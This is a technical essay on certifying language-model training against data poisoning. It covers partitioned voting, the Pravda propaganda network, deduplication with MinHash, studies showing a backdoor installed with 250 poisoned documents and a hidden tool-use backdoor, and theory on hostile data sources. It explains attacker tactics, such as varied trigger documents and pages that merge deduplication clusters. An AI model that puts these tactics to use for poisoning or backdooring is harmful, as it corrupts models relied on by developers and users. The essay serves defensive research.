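According to the Wikipedia article *Pravda network*, many of the network's sites moved in 2024 to versions of a single main domain. This changed how many votes a certificate would have to allow for. If a developer hashed full hostnames, the 182 addresses could change up to 182 votes. Hashing registered domains would reduce that to perhaps 40, if the 140 subdomains all belong to the main domain, and grouping by operator would reduce it to one. The operator had no reason to consider this, but one who did would keep every site on its own domain, which at $12 each would cost less than $2,200 a year for all 182.

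The network's output is harder to establish than its size. Meduza (2025), citing the watchdog group NewsGuard, reports that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That number was probably extrapolated. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, of about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or just over 3.6 million a year. Many of the articles repeat each other. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that in early February 2026, more than twenty of the sites carried the same unsupported story about a call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister.

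#### Training data or web search?

The American Sunlight Project thinks the network's main purpose is to get into training data, since hardly anyone reads the sites. Whether it has succeeded is disputed. The best-known evidence is NewsGuard's March 2025 finding that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses. But a chatbot can repeat a claim it learned in training or one it just found through a web search, so the 33% doesn't measure how often the claims came from training.

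The dates suggest that the models picked up the claims through search rather than training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, four months before NewsGuard published its result. Models already in use by then can't have learned much from 37 pages. The same claims could have entered their training data from elsewhere, because the network mostly recycles existing propaganda and AI companies also run their own crawlers. Search can produce the effect, though. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked models about territorial disputes and supplied them with articles from one country's state media, and the answers moved toward that country's claims.

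The case that models train on the network's pages has since become stronger. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the English-language pages. DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had memorised them, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data ending in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. DFRLab tested the model on older propaganda instead. Common Crawl had archived one 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT at least 17 times, and when given its opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

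Being in the archive is therefore not enough, though a test for word-for-word recall will miss weaker effects. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured an effect on opinions directly by continuing to train an open model with 13 billion parameters on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese state news on similar topics had a weaker effect. The dose was concentrated and the model had seen little Chinese before, so the result shows that training on propaganda can shift answers, but not how much 40,000 pages among billions would shift them.

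DFRLab's conclusion that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is stronger than the evidence supports. For now, web search explains the chatbot results better than training does, though influence through training remains plausible for newer models.

A poisoning certificate covers only training, not what a model reads through search. If models look up a Pravda article while answering a question, even a unanimous vote of 500 models guarantees nothing, since all 500 may read the same article. The problem is also easier to fix in search, because the company running the chatbot can block the site without retraining anything.

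### Common ownership as a unit

Grouping sites by operator would put all 182 Pravda addresses in one partition, where they could change only one vote. Developers have already excluded the network from training data as a group. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a training pipeline that left out domains sanctioned under EU law, including the network's, and calls this probably the first such filtering in language-model training.

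A partial list still helps. If the developer recognised 150 of the 182 addresses as belonging together and hashed the other 32 separately, the network could change up to 33 votes. The result of a lopsided vote among 100 models could still hold after that many changes.

However, the partition vote works because an attacker can't move other people's examples between partitions, and this can fail if the developer infers ownership from features that sites share, such as a design template or a visitor-tracking code. An attacker who copied a newspaper's tracking code could make the developer treat the newspaper and the attacker's site as one source. If the merged group then gets a new partition, all of the newspaper's pages move with it, so one forged feature changes at least two models. The developer has to take the list of owners from records that the attacker can't alter, and finalize it before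 looking at the data.

For state media, such a list nearly exists. Li and colleagues matched 640 outlets from a global database of state media to 1,183 web addresses, which a language model suggested and people checked. The developer still has to decide who the owner is. Counting by outlet treats two broadcasters run by the same government as independent. Counting by government means that in a language like Uyghur, where state media supply 17.8% of all web pages in the dataset, a large part of what can be learned about the language might have only a few votes. The database's classifications also change. In 2025 the agency behind Voice of America was reclassified from independent to state-controlled, which affected 58% of the American pages even though no domain had changed owners.

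An operator who wants to avoid being grouped can register sites through different companies, host them in different places and give them different designs. Paying or persuading independent sites to carry the material is more effective, because those sites have no common owner to find. DFRLab found a similar case in Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms. Most of Glassbridge's own pages reached Common Crawl without their text, which loads only in a browser. But its sites also carried paid press releases that loaded as ordinary text, and Llama reproduced one of them, from a Chinese state broadcaster, almost word for word.

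Propaganda also spreads without payment. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages. They found that a blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

### Common text as a unit

If the operator is hidden, a developer could still group documents by shared wording. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of a large training set for long passages that matched state-scripted or state-approved news. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Only 12% of these documents were on a known government or news domain, so a list of such domains would have missed the other 88%.

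Counting by near-duplicate cluster works well when one operator copies the same article across many sites. It works less well when the operator translates each article into dozens of languages, as the Pravda network does, because the translations share few words.

It fails almost completely against Poison Fountain, a protest project that began around the start of 2026. Futurism describes the project as a call to action for website owners who object to AI companies' use of their pages. Participating owners pass AI crawlers on to a central service, which generates new text or code for each request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses and found that 98% were unique. In a sample they checked by hand, 68% contained an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic.

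The material looks normal enough to get past automatic filters. A standard set of filters for training data passed 93.6% of the code samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Little of the material seems to have reached web archives so far. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three public addresses that serve the output of such tools, including output from tools designed mainly to waste a crawler's time.

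Poison Fountain is an awkward case for a certificate. If 300 websites take part, they have 300 domains, 300 independent owners and texts that are nearly all different, but one developer controls the contents. Between February and June 2026, that developer released 11 new versions of the generator, and each took effect on every site without the owners doing anything. The appropriate unit to count is therefore the shared origin of the text. But an ordinary crawl files each page under the site that sent it, so a model developer has no obvious way to see that origin.

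### Separating visitors' text from the site's own

Separating what visitors write from what the site publishes would handle comments better than any grouping of domains. A developer could extract the comments from every page, train one of the 100 models on all of them, and train the other 99 on the sites' own text, partitioned by domain. Someone who comments on 250 sites, or on 250,000, could then change only one vote. Like hashing by domain, this extends the partition vote and would need testing.

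The extraction must catch every comment, because any comment misclassified as article text goes into the site's own partition and counts against the budget there. The developer must also separate the comments before running the quality filters. Otherwise a comment could lower a good article's score below the threshold and remove it from the training set, which also counts as poisoning. In the simulation, 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their original comments and 5.5% with the inserted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant.

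One model for all visitors' text may be too few. Forums and question-and-answer sites consist almost entirely of such text, and much of their practical knowledge would be missing from the other 99 models' training data. The developer could instead give visitors' text ten of the 100 models. A commenter might then change ten votes, but a unanimous vote would still withstand 39 hostile domains in addition to any number of comments, or 40 if ties go to the right answer. Giving visitors' text more models reduces the number of hostile site owners the vote can withstand.

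Graf and colleagues propose simpler versions of the same idea, without a proof. A developer could remove all comments or filter them more strictly. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, so this would remove little text outside forums. A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added visitor text as suspicious. The last idea resembles the waiting period for Wikipedia, except that on most websites nobody checks the new text during the wait.

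Website owners can help by moderating comments, limiting how fast people can post, or requiring an account, though requiring an account does little where accounts are free. Because WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, a change to its default settings could reach most of them at once.

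## Near-duplicate documents and what deduplication changes

People who run site networks or post comments in bulk often publish the same text many times, sometimes with small changes. Developers commonly deduplicate their data, removing repeated or nearly repeated items before training, so many of these copies never reach a model. Whether this makes a poisoning certificate more useful depends on how different two texts must be to escape removal, and on whether the developer removes copies before or after dividing the data into partitions.

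### Copies inside Deep Partition Aggregation

Exact copies gain an attacker nothing against DPA. Levine and Feizi define the training set as a set in the mathematical sense, which either contains an item or doesn't, so inserting the same labelled image a thousand times is the same as inserting it once. Even if a developer leaves the repeats in the file, they all share a partition and can change only one vote. (Such a developer has to adjust the counting slightly. Under the set definition, a second copy of an honest image is no change at all, yet it does change what one model trains on. Counting the distinct images whose number of copies the attacker changed solves this.)

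Near-copies can fall in different partitions. Making one pixel a single step brighter raises the pixel sum by one and moves the image to the next partition. Thirty-one versions of a photograph that differ only in this way would look identical to a person but fall in 31 different partitions, one more than the certificate covers in the earlier vote of 150 to 90. But if one pixel gets brighter and another gets darker by the same amount, the sum and the partition stay the same.

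When an ordinary hash of a document's text determines its partition, changing one comma moves the document to an effectively random partition. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) therefore counts 30 near-copies of one article as 30 poisoned examples, the same as 30 unrelated articles.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

A developer has to find near-copies before treating them as one item, and what counts as a duplicate is partly a matter of choice. *DataComp-LM* (2024) calls the notion poorly defined because it can mean an exact copy, a page that differs only in its header or footer, or a page of mostly original text that contains widely repeated boilerplate.

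The usual measure for whole documents is Jaccard similarity. The developer lists every run of five consecutive words in each of two documents, then divides the number of runs that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The result is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts that share no runs. In a page of 1,000 words, changing one word in the middle alters five of the 996 runs and gives a similarity of 0.99. Changing every 40th word reduces it to about 0.78, and changing every 20th word to about 0.60.

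Ten billion documents form about 50 billion billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash is a shortcut that replaces each document with a short list of numbers. For each entry in the list, a different hash function turns every five-word run in the document into a number, and the developer keeps only the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly J, because the run with the smallest number is equally likely to be any of the runs in the two documents, and the numbers match only if both documents contain that run.

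Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions, divided into 14 bands of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. The chance of agreement in a given band is J^8, so the chance of no agreement in any of the 14 is (1 − J^8)^14. The chance of detecting a pair is therefore

1 − (1 − J^8)^14,

or, with b bands of r hashes,

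1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

The table compares these settings with those of RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset whose developers used 9,000 hashes for each document.

| Similarity of the pair | FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

More hashes make the cutoff sharper but take more computation and storage, and Penedo and colleagues accepted the less certain results near the threshold to save both. (They are also the source for the 450 bands of 20. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) has the two numbers the other way round, which is probably a slip, since 20 bands of 450 would miss four out of five pairs with a similarity of 0.99.)

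MinHash works especially well on text made from a template, such as licences that differ only in the names, or filler text that many websites publish to attract search engines.

The last step is to build clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one near-duplicate cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. The FineWeb developers then kept only one randomly chosen document from each cluster.

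### Would deduplication have merged the 250 documents?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is the source of the figure of 250 poisoned documents. It reports on 72 language models of four sizes, trained from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and three runs per configuration. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked reliably with 250.

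Each poisoned document opened with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. The excerpts varied in length and the gibberish was new each time, so the documents shared almost nothing except the trigger, which is too short to raise their similarity much.

The researchers didn't test deduplication, but the formula implies that it would almost certainly have kept all 250 documents. Even if two of them shared 5% of their five-word runs, far more than random text would produce, MinHash would match them less than once in a billion tries, and the documents form only 31,125 pairs. A filter that removes garbled text would be a much greater obstacle.

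A second backdoor in the same study made a model switch from English to German. Each poisoned document was an ordinary text with the trigger added and a passage replaced by its German translation. These documents would also survive deduplication, since their wording comes from different texts.

The attack is therefore 250 units whether counted in documents or in near-duplicate clusters. One text copied 250 times would be a single cluster, but the study doesn't show that such an attack works. A propagandist who wants every document to carry the same claim has less freedom to vary the wording than someone producing gibberish. But the study of web comments found that a short repeated passage survives deduplication when the rest of each page is unique.

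### Number or share

Deduplication removes honest data as well as poisoned documents, so its effect on an attack depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. The gibberish backdoor needed a fixed number. The 250 documents worked equally well on the smallest model, where they were 0.0035% of the training tokens, and on the largest, where they were 0.00016%. If the attack had needed a fixed share, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

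The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

A later experiment supports the pattern, but with different numbers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to install a backdoor by fine-tuning a model with four billion parameters. The backdoor makes the model use a software tool without the user's knowledge. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples were nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. So 250 is not a universal threshold, but in all of these experiments adding clean data didn't protect the model much.

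In the tests with the German backdoor, putting more poisoned documents in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs many separate steps to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. When the researchers trained one poisoned model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared.

The share does matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, grows. In their own training runs the damage roughly followed a power law,

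damage ≈ C × ε^a,

where C is a constant and a was not a whole number. This is surprising because they prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share around the best clean model, a should generally be 2, so that halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter.

They explain the discrepancy with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner caps the influence of extreme examples to limit the damage from poison. Raising the cap lets it learn more from rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence. Balancing these effects produces an exponent below 2 that depends on the amount of data. If q measures how quickly extreme examples become rarer (a larger q means faster), the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the data grows only in proportion to the number of features the model must learn, and 2 − 2/q when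 data is plentiful. For q = 3 these are 0.6 and about 1.33, so halving the poisoned share reduces the damage by 34% in the first case and 60% in the second.

The theory doesn't contradict the finding about 250 documents, because Halder and colleagues measured general quality rather than whether a backdoor works, and they used larger shares of poison. A plausible reason for the difference is that clean pages almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them teaches the model little about what to do when it appears. Every clean page does, however, help correct the damage to how the model handles ordinary text.

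Deduplication can therefore increase the share of poisoned documents in a dataset. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across their entire collection, it shrank from about 36 trillion tokens to four trillion. If it had contained 250 dissimilar poisoned documents, all could have survived, which would have raised their share ninefold. On the evidence above, this increase would matter little for a backdoor but could worsen any damage to the model's general quality.

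### What repetition teaches a model

Developers remove duplicates mainly for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Katherine Lee and colleagues made the case for deduplication in a 2021 paper, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They used MinHash to find near-copies of whole documents and a suffix array (a sorted index of every position in the text) to find passages of at least 50 tokens that appear more than once. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) studied how repetition affects models of different sizes and examined the models' internal workings for the causes.

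*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that a model still learns something from text it has seen before, but each further repetition adds more harm from overfitting than the last. This harm grows faster for larger models and for smaller collections of unique text.

Near-copies affect a model in much the same way as exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied copyright traps, unique passages that writers hide in their work so they can later tell whether a model trained on it. They inserted ten versions of a different 100-token passage into each of 100 books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the result. They then measured how well a test could distinguish passages the model had seen from similar ones it hadn't. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

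| What the book contained | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy of the passage | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 |
| Ten versions, 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

In the table, one of the ten versions is always the original passage, and only the other nine have tokens replaced. Even when a third of the tokens in those nine were replaced, the versions left a clearer trace than a single copy. Yet deduplication can miss versions with far fewer changes. With eight replacements at random positions, the longest run of text shared by any two versions averaged 42 tokens, too short for a search for runs of at least 50. MinHash wouldn't help either, because it compares whole documents and the passage is a tiny part of a book.

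Given this experiment, it is unsafe to assume that removing exact copies removes the effect of repetition. But the experiment measured memory of a passage, so it doesn't prove that near-copies of a poisoned document would together install a backdoor. Shilov and colleagues warn that someone could use the technique to plant misinformation.

Near-copies are also common when no attacker has planted them. Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 passages that each appeared at least 32 times in The Pile, a widely used text dataset. Almost 30% had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens, and 10% had more near-copies than exact copies.

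### How one page can count several times

Common Crawl revisits many of the same pages, so a page that stays online can enter a training set again with each new crawl. FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, combines 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024. Its developers first tried to remove near-copies across all of them, starting with the newest crawl and working backwards. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls, but models trained on what remained were hardly better than models trained without deduplication.

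To find out why, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl, one on the text that deduplication had kept and the other on the text it had removed (after taking out repeats within the removed text). The kept text was worse, with more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. This is probably because good pages tend to stay online, so newer crawls contained copies of them and deduplication deleted the older copies.

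They therefore removed near-copies only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. They also tried keeping only one copy of each web address, but this removed another 71.5% of the tokens and made the models worse, so they dropped the idea. The size of that cut means that the average address still appears about three and a half times in the collection, measured in tokens.

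*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a stricter procedure for an openly published language model. The developers first removed exact copies across the whole collection, leaving 12.7 billion documents. They divided these into 32 groups, called shards, and ran MinHash separately in each. They then used suffix arrays to remove repeated passages, with the data split into 56 shards. About 9.7 billion documents remained.

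When MinHash runs separately on each shard, it does not compare near-copies in different shards. If documents are assigned to the 32 shards at random, two near-copies have a one in 32 chance of landing in the same shard. A cluster of 250 near-copies would then be reduced to about 32 copies, one in each shard, unless the final stage removed their shared text.

The next table applies these methods to a poisoned page that stays online for ten crawls. In the last column, a date or a sidebar changes between crawls, but the copies stay similar enough for MinHash to match every pair it compares.

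| Deduplication | Copies kept if the page never changes | Copies kept if it changes slightly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| MinHash within each crawl, as in FineWeb | 10 | 10 |
| Exact copies everywhere, then MinHash in 32 random shards, as in Olmo 3 | 1 | about 9 |
| MinHash across all crawls | 1 | 1 |
| One copy per web address | 1 | 1 |

In FineWeb, 25 poisoned pages that stayed online for ten crawls could thus supply 250 documents. It is unknown whether they would work as well as 250 different documents.

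The number of votes the page can change depends on how the developer divides the data. If the developer hashes the content, ten slightly different versions can change ten votes, but ten identical copies can change only one. If the developer hashes the web address, the page can change only one vote in either case, because all the versions stay together. A developer who trains one model per crawl, as in temporal aggregation, has to allow for ten changed votes even if the page's content stays the same.

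Some developers deliberately repeat documents after removing duplicates. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, removes near-copies across all the text in each language but records how many documents each cluster contained. A developer can use this count to decide how often to repeat the surviving document. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, gives more weight to documents from larger clusters but caps the weight for very large clusters because these are often spam or boilerplate. The Olmo 3 developers also repeat text they rate as high quality.

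Weighting deduplicated documents by their number of copies can restore some of the influence an attacker lost to deduplication. Twenty near-copies of a poisoned page may collapse into one document, which the developer then trains on several times. The repeats stay within one partition, so they still affect only one model's vote, but that model trains on the poisoned page more often. An attacker could also publish copies of someone else's page, which would increase that page's weight and change the model trained on it.

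### The cluster as a certified unit

Hashing an identifier for the whole cluster would stop near-copies from spreading over many partitions, because every version of an article would go to the same one. However, the DPA proof would not establish that a certificate of 30 then covers 30 clusters of any size. The proof requires that an example's partition depend only on that example, and a document's cluster depends on which other documents are in the dataset.

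Suppose two honest articles each contain 300 five-word runs and share 200 of them. Together they contain 400 different runs, so their similarity is 200/400 = 0.5, and MinHash will probably leave them in separate clusters. If someone then inserts a page that combines both articles and contains all 400 runs, its similarity to each article is 300/400 = 0.75. MinHash will detect each match about 77% of the time, so in more than half of cases it will detect both and merge the two clusters. If the first had 5,000 documents and the second had 3,000, a single insertion may move at least 3,000 honest documents to another partition.

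One inserted document can change at most 15 votes. In each band, MinHash puts a document in a bucket with all the others that have the same eight numbers. Everything in a bucket already belongs to one cluster, so a new document can join at most one existing cluster per band, or 14 in total. Merging those clusters can change the 14 partitions that held them, plus one more if the merged cluster gets a new identifier. In the vote of 150 to 90, the prediction stays the same after 30 changed votes, so at 15 votes per document the certificate falls from 30 documents to two.

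Most inserted documents would join one cluster or none, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which a document joins 14. That limit holds only if sharing a bucket is enough to put documents in the same cluster. The Olmo 3 developers also compute the exact similarity of each candidate pair, which eliminates accidental matches. Two documents in one bucket can then belong to different clusters, so a new document that resembles both may join more than 14 clusters.

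An attacker who inserts enough linking pages could also join thousands of honest clusters into one. All of the attacker's pages would then count as one hostile cluster, even though they could have changed every partition, so a budget counted in clusters would not limit the attack.

#### Removing copies before dividing the data

Ordinary deduplication has the same weakness if the developer deduplicates before applying DPA. A page that links 14 clusters merges them into one, so deduplication keeps one document instead of 14. If it keeps the attacker's page, a single insertion has removed 14 honest documents and added a poisoned one, making 15 changes to the data DPA receives. A certificate of 30 for the deduplicated data would again guarantee protection against only two documents inserted before deduplication.

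Even that assumes a stable rule for choosing which document to keep, such as the one with the smallest hash. If the developer chooses at random, inserting one document could shift the sequence of random numbers and change the choice in every later cluster. Exact copies don't cause this problem, because it makes no difference which one the developer keeps.

Removing repeated passages is riskier still. If a new page quotes a long, previously unique passage from each of 1,000 clean pages, every quoted passage now appears twice, and a program that cuts repeated text might remove the passages from the clean pages. Inserting one page would then alter 1,000 documents across many partitions.

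#### A key that depends on one document

A developer can keep the original proof by computing a key from each document alone and hashing that key to choose the partition. The simplest version ignores capitalization, punctuation and digits, so a changed date or comma doesn't move the page to another partition. The key can also be a single MinHash number. Two pages with a similarity of 0.9 then share a key 90% of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.75 do so 75% of the time. Adding more numbers to the key separates near-copies more often. With eight numbers, pages with a similarity of 0.75 would share a key only 10% of the time.

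With any such key, one inserted document can change only one vote, and documents with the same key can change only the same vote. A certificate of 30 therefore covers any number of inserted documents with at most 30 different keys between them. But an attacker who knows the hash function can write near-copies with different keys. Choosing the function at random after collecting the data would prevent this, although the number of keys would then depend on the random choice.

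No key of this kind can keep all near-copies together. Someone could turn a recipe into a news report by changing one word at a time, with each version a near-copy of the previous one. If near-copies always had the same key, the recipe and the news report would share a key, as would every other pair of documents, and all the data would end up in one partition. A developer therefore has to choose between clusters that depend on other documents and keys that sometimes separate near-copies.

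#### Dividing the data first

The developer can avoid most of these difficulties by partitioning the data first and then deduplicating each partition separately. An inserted page may still merge clusters or delete honest documents, but only in its own partition, whose vote it could already change. The certificate of k stays at k as long as deduplicating the same partition always gives the same result. FineWeb's method already fits a vote in which each model trains on one crawl, because near-copies in one crawl never cause deletions in another.

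Deduplication in this order doesn't increase the number of documents that a given vote gap covers. Thirty near-copies in 30 partitions still count as 30, and exact copies already counted as one. Deduplication could help indirectly if cleaner data makes the models more accurate and their votes less divided, but no experiment described here measured that.

Dividing the dataset before removing near-copies also preserves useful repetition in unpoisoned data. Suppose 500 websites carry near-copies of the same reliable explanation, and the developer hashes each page's text into one of 100 partitions. About 99 of the 100 models will train on at least one version. If the developer instead removes near-copies across the whole dataset first, only one model will train on the explanation, and the others may outvote that model, as in the earlier example of the rare instrument.

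## What theory gains from knowing the source of each example

The certificates described so far use an example's source, if at all, only to choose its partition. Learning theory gives a stronger reason to record the source. If an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, and the learning algorithm has no record of which examples share a source, some error will remain however much data the developer collects. An algorithm that uses such a record can sometimes eliminate that error.

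### The error that more data can't remove

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled photographs of mushrooms, and an attacker supplied 100 of them. Two rules for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones agree on every species but one. That species appears in 100 of the 900 photographs from honest contributors, always correctly labelled as edible. The attacker's 100 photographs all show this species, labelled as poisonous.

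The learner now has 100 photographs for each answer. It would have the same data if the species were poisonous and the attacker had lied in the other direction, so it can only guess. A wrong guess means misclassifying the species every time, an error of 100/900, or 11%. A million photographs in the same proportions would not help.

If α is the attacker's share of the data, no learner can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α) against an attacker who corrupts each example with probability α. Kearns and Li proved this in 1993, as Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) recount in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. An attacker who can look through the data first and choose which examples to corrupt is more dangerous, because no learner can then get its error below 2α more than half the time. For an attacker with a tenth of the data, 2α is 20%.

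### When whole sources are hostile

Konstantinov and colleagues studied a learner that knows which of N sources each example came from. Each source supplies m examples, and an attacker corrupts a share α of the sources. The attacker can replace everything in the corrupted sources, knows the learning method, and can see all the honest data. They proved that when fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, the error can get as close as desired to the best possible if each source supplies enough examples.

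The learner filters the sources and then trains normally on those that remain. It measures the distance between two sources as the largest difference between any candidate rule's error rates on them, and it keeps a source that is close to at least half of the others. Honest sources pass because they are in the majority and resemble each other once they are large enough. A hostile source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source. In that case no candidate rule's error rate on it can be far from the true rate, so including it does little damage.

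In the mushroom example, suppose that ten of 100 photographers are hostile and send only mislabelled pictures of the disputed species. The rule that calls the species edible makes no mistakes on an honest photographer's pictures and is wrong on every picture from a hostile one, so the filter removes all ten. To pass the filter, a hostile photographer's pictures can differ from an honest photographer's by no more than chance would explain. Among 100 honest pictures, the number showing the species typically varies by about three, or 3%. Among 10,000 it varies by about 31, or 0.3%. An attacker can therefore mislabel a smaller share of the pictures in a larger source without being detected.

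The error bound reflects this. If h is the number of honest sources, the learner's error exceeds the best possible by at most about

1/√(hm) + α/√m,

leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming a learner that improves with more data at the usual rate. The first term is the error from having a limited amount of honest data, and would be there without an attacker. The second is the damage that hostile sources can do while passing the filter. The table gives both terms when a tenth of the sources are hostile.

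| Sources | Examples in each | Limited honest data | Hostile sources | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0100 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.002 |

The last two rows have a million examples each, but the bound is five times lower when the examples come from fewer, larger sources. The table also shows why honest parties should cooperate. A hospital that trained alone on 10,000 records would have a bound of 0.01 in these units, compared with 0.002 if it joined 99 others, ten of which were hostile.

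These figures are useful only for comparison. With the constants included and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 48 percentage points for 100 sources of 100 examples, which is close to no guarantee. For 100 sources of 10,000 examples, it is at least 4.7 points. Both figures omit further terms that depend on the learner's complexity. The bound is also weaker if the attacker can choose which sources to corrupt after seeing all the data. The α in the second term is then replaced by its fourth root, which raises it from 0.1 to 0.56, although Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this comes from their method of proof.

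#### Two things that don't work

Konstantinov and colleagues proved that pooling all the examples and training with a robust method that ignores their sources can't work in general. For any such method there is a learning problem with a perfect solution, and an attacker confined to a fixed set of sources, for which the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) more than one time in 20, where α is the fraction of sources that are hostile. With a tenth of the sources hostile, that is 1.4%, no matter how much data there is. This attacker is no stronger than the one the filter defeats, so the improvement must come from knowing the sources.

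Adding more sources of the same size isn't enough either. Even when a perfect solution exists, any learner can face an error above α/(8m), again more than one time in 20. With ten examples per source and a tenth of the sources hostile, that threshold is 0.125%, whether there are 100 sources or 100 million. The error is small, but only larger sources can reduce it.

That result assumes the attacker's share stays the same as sources are added. If the attacker has ten sources and can't get more, each new honest source reduces that share, and learning proceeds about as fast as it would without an attacker. Certificates set their budgets as fixed numbers, while this theory uses shares, so it gives little reassurance where an attacker can open accounts as fast as honest users do.

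The theorem also bounds only the average error on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor hardly affects that error. A learner could satisfy the bound and still have the backdoor from the earlier experiments with 250 documents.

### How well websites fit the theory

The proof assumes that every honest source draws its examples from the same distribution, but websites don't. A museum's photographs of rare instruments look nothing like a shoe shop's product pictures, so the filter could reject the museum for being unusual. Loosening the filter enough to accept the museum would also let in hostile sites that are equally unusual.

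A 2018 proof by Mingda Qiao, which Konstantinov and colleagues discuss, shows that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. If honest sources have different kinds of inputs but agree on how to label them, a learner can find a good rule for each source separately despite the attacker, but it can't reliably find the single rule for all sources that a developer of a general model wants.

The assumption that sources are equal in size also fits poorly, since many domains supply only a handful of examples. A site with one photograph gives the filter almost nothing to compare. The developer could drop every domain with fewer than 1,000 images, but this would make it cheaper for an attacker to control a majority of those left. LAION-400M has 5.6 million domains, and buying an equal number of hostile ones at $7 each would cost about $39 million. If, hypothetically, only 10,000 domains were large enough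 to keep, matching them would cost $70,000, plus the effort of filling the hostile domains with images.

Running the filter on 5.6 million domains would also take about 16 trillion pairwise comparisons, each requiring a search through all the rules the model could learn. Konstantinov and colleagues studied only how much data is needed, not how much computation.

#### Honest sources that differ

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017), an earlier paper, quantifies the differences between honest sources. Qiao and Valiant consider millions of people typing on their phones. The task is to learn how often each word follows a given phrase, or which word people mean by a certain typo. Each person provides a small batch of data, and a few may try to manipulate the result. Qiao and Valiant compare such manipulation to the campaign that made George W. Bush's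 biography a top search result for "miserable failure".

Let m be the number of samples in a batch, α the share of hostile batches, and η the largest distance between an honest person's word frequencies and the true ones. The best achievable error is of the order of

η + α/√m,

even with infinitely many batches. If everyone honest has the same habits, η is zero. With one batch in 1,000 hostile and 100 samples in each, the second term is 0.0001. Without knowing which samples belong together, the attacker could shift the estimate by about 0.001, so knowing the batches helps by a factor of ten.

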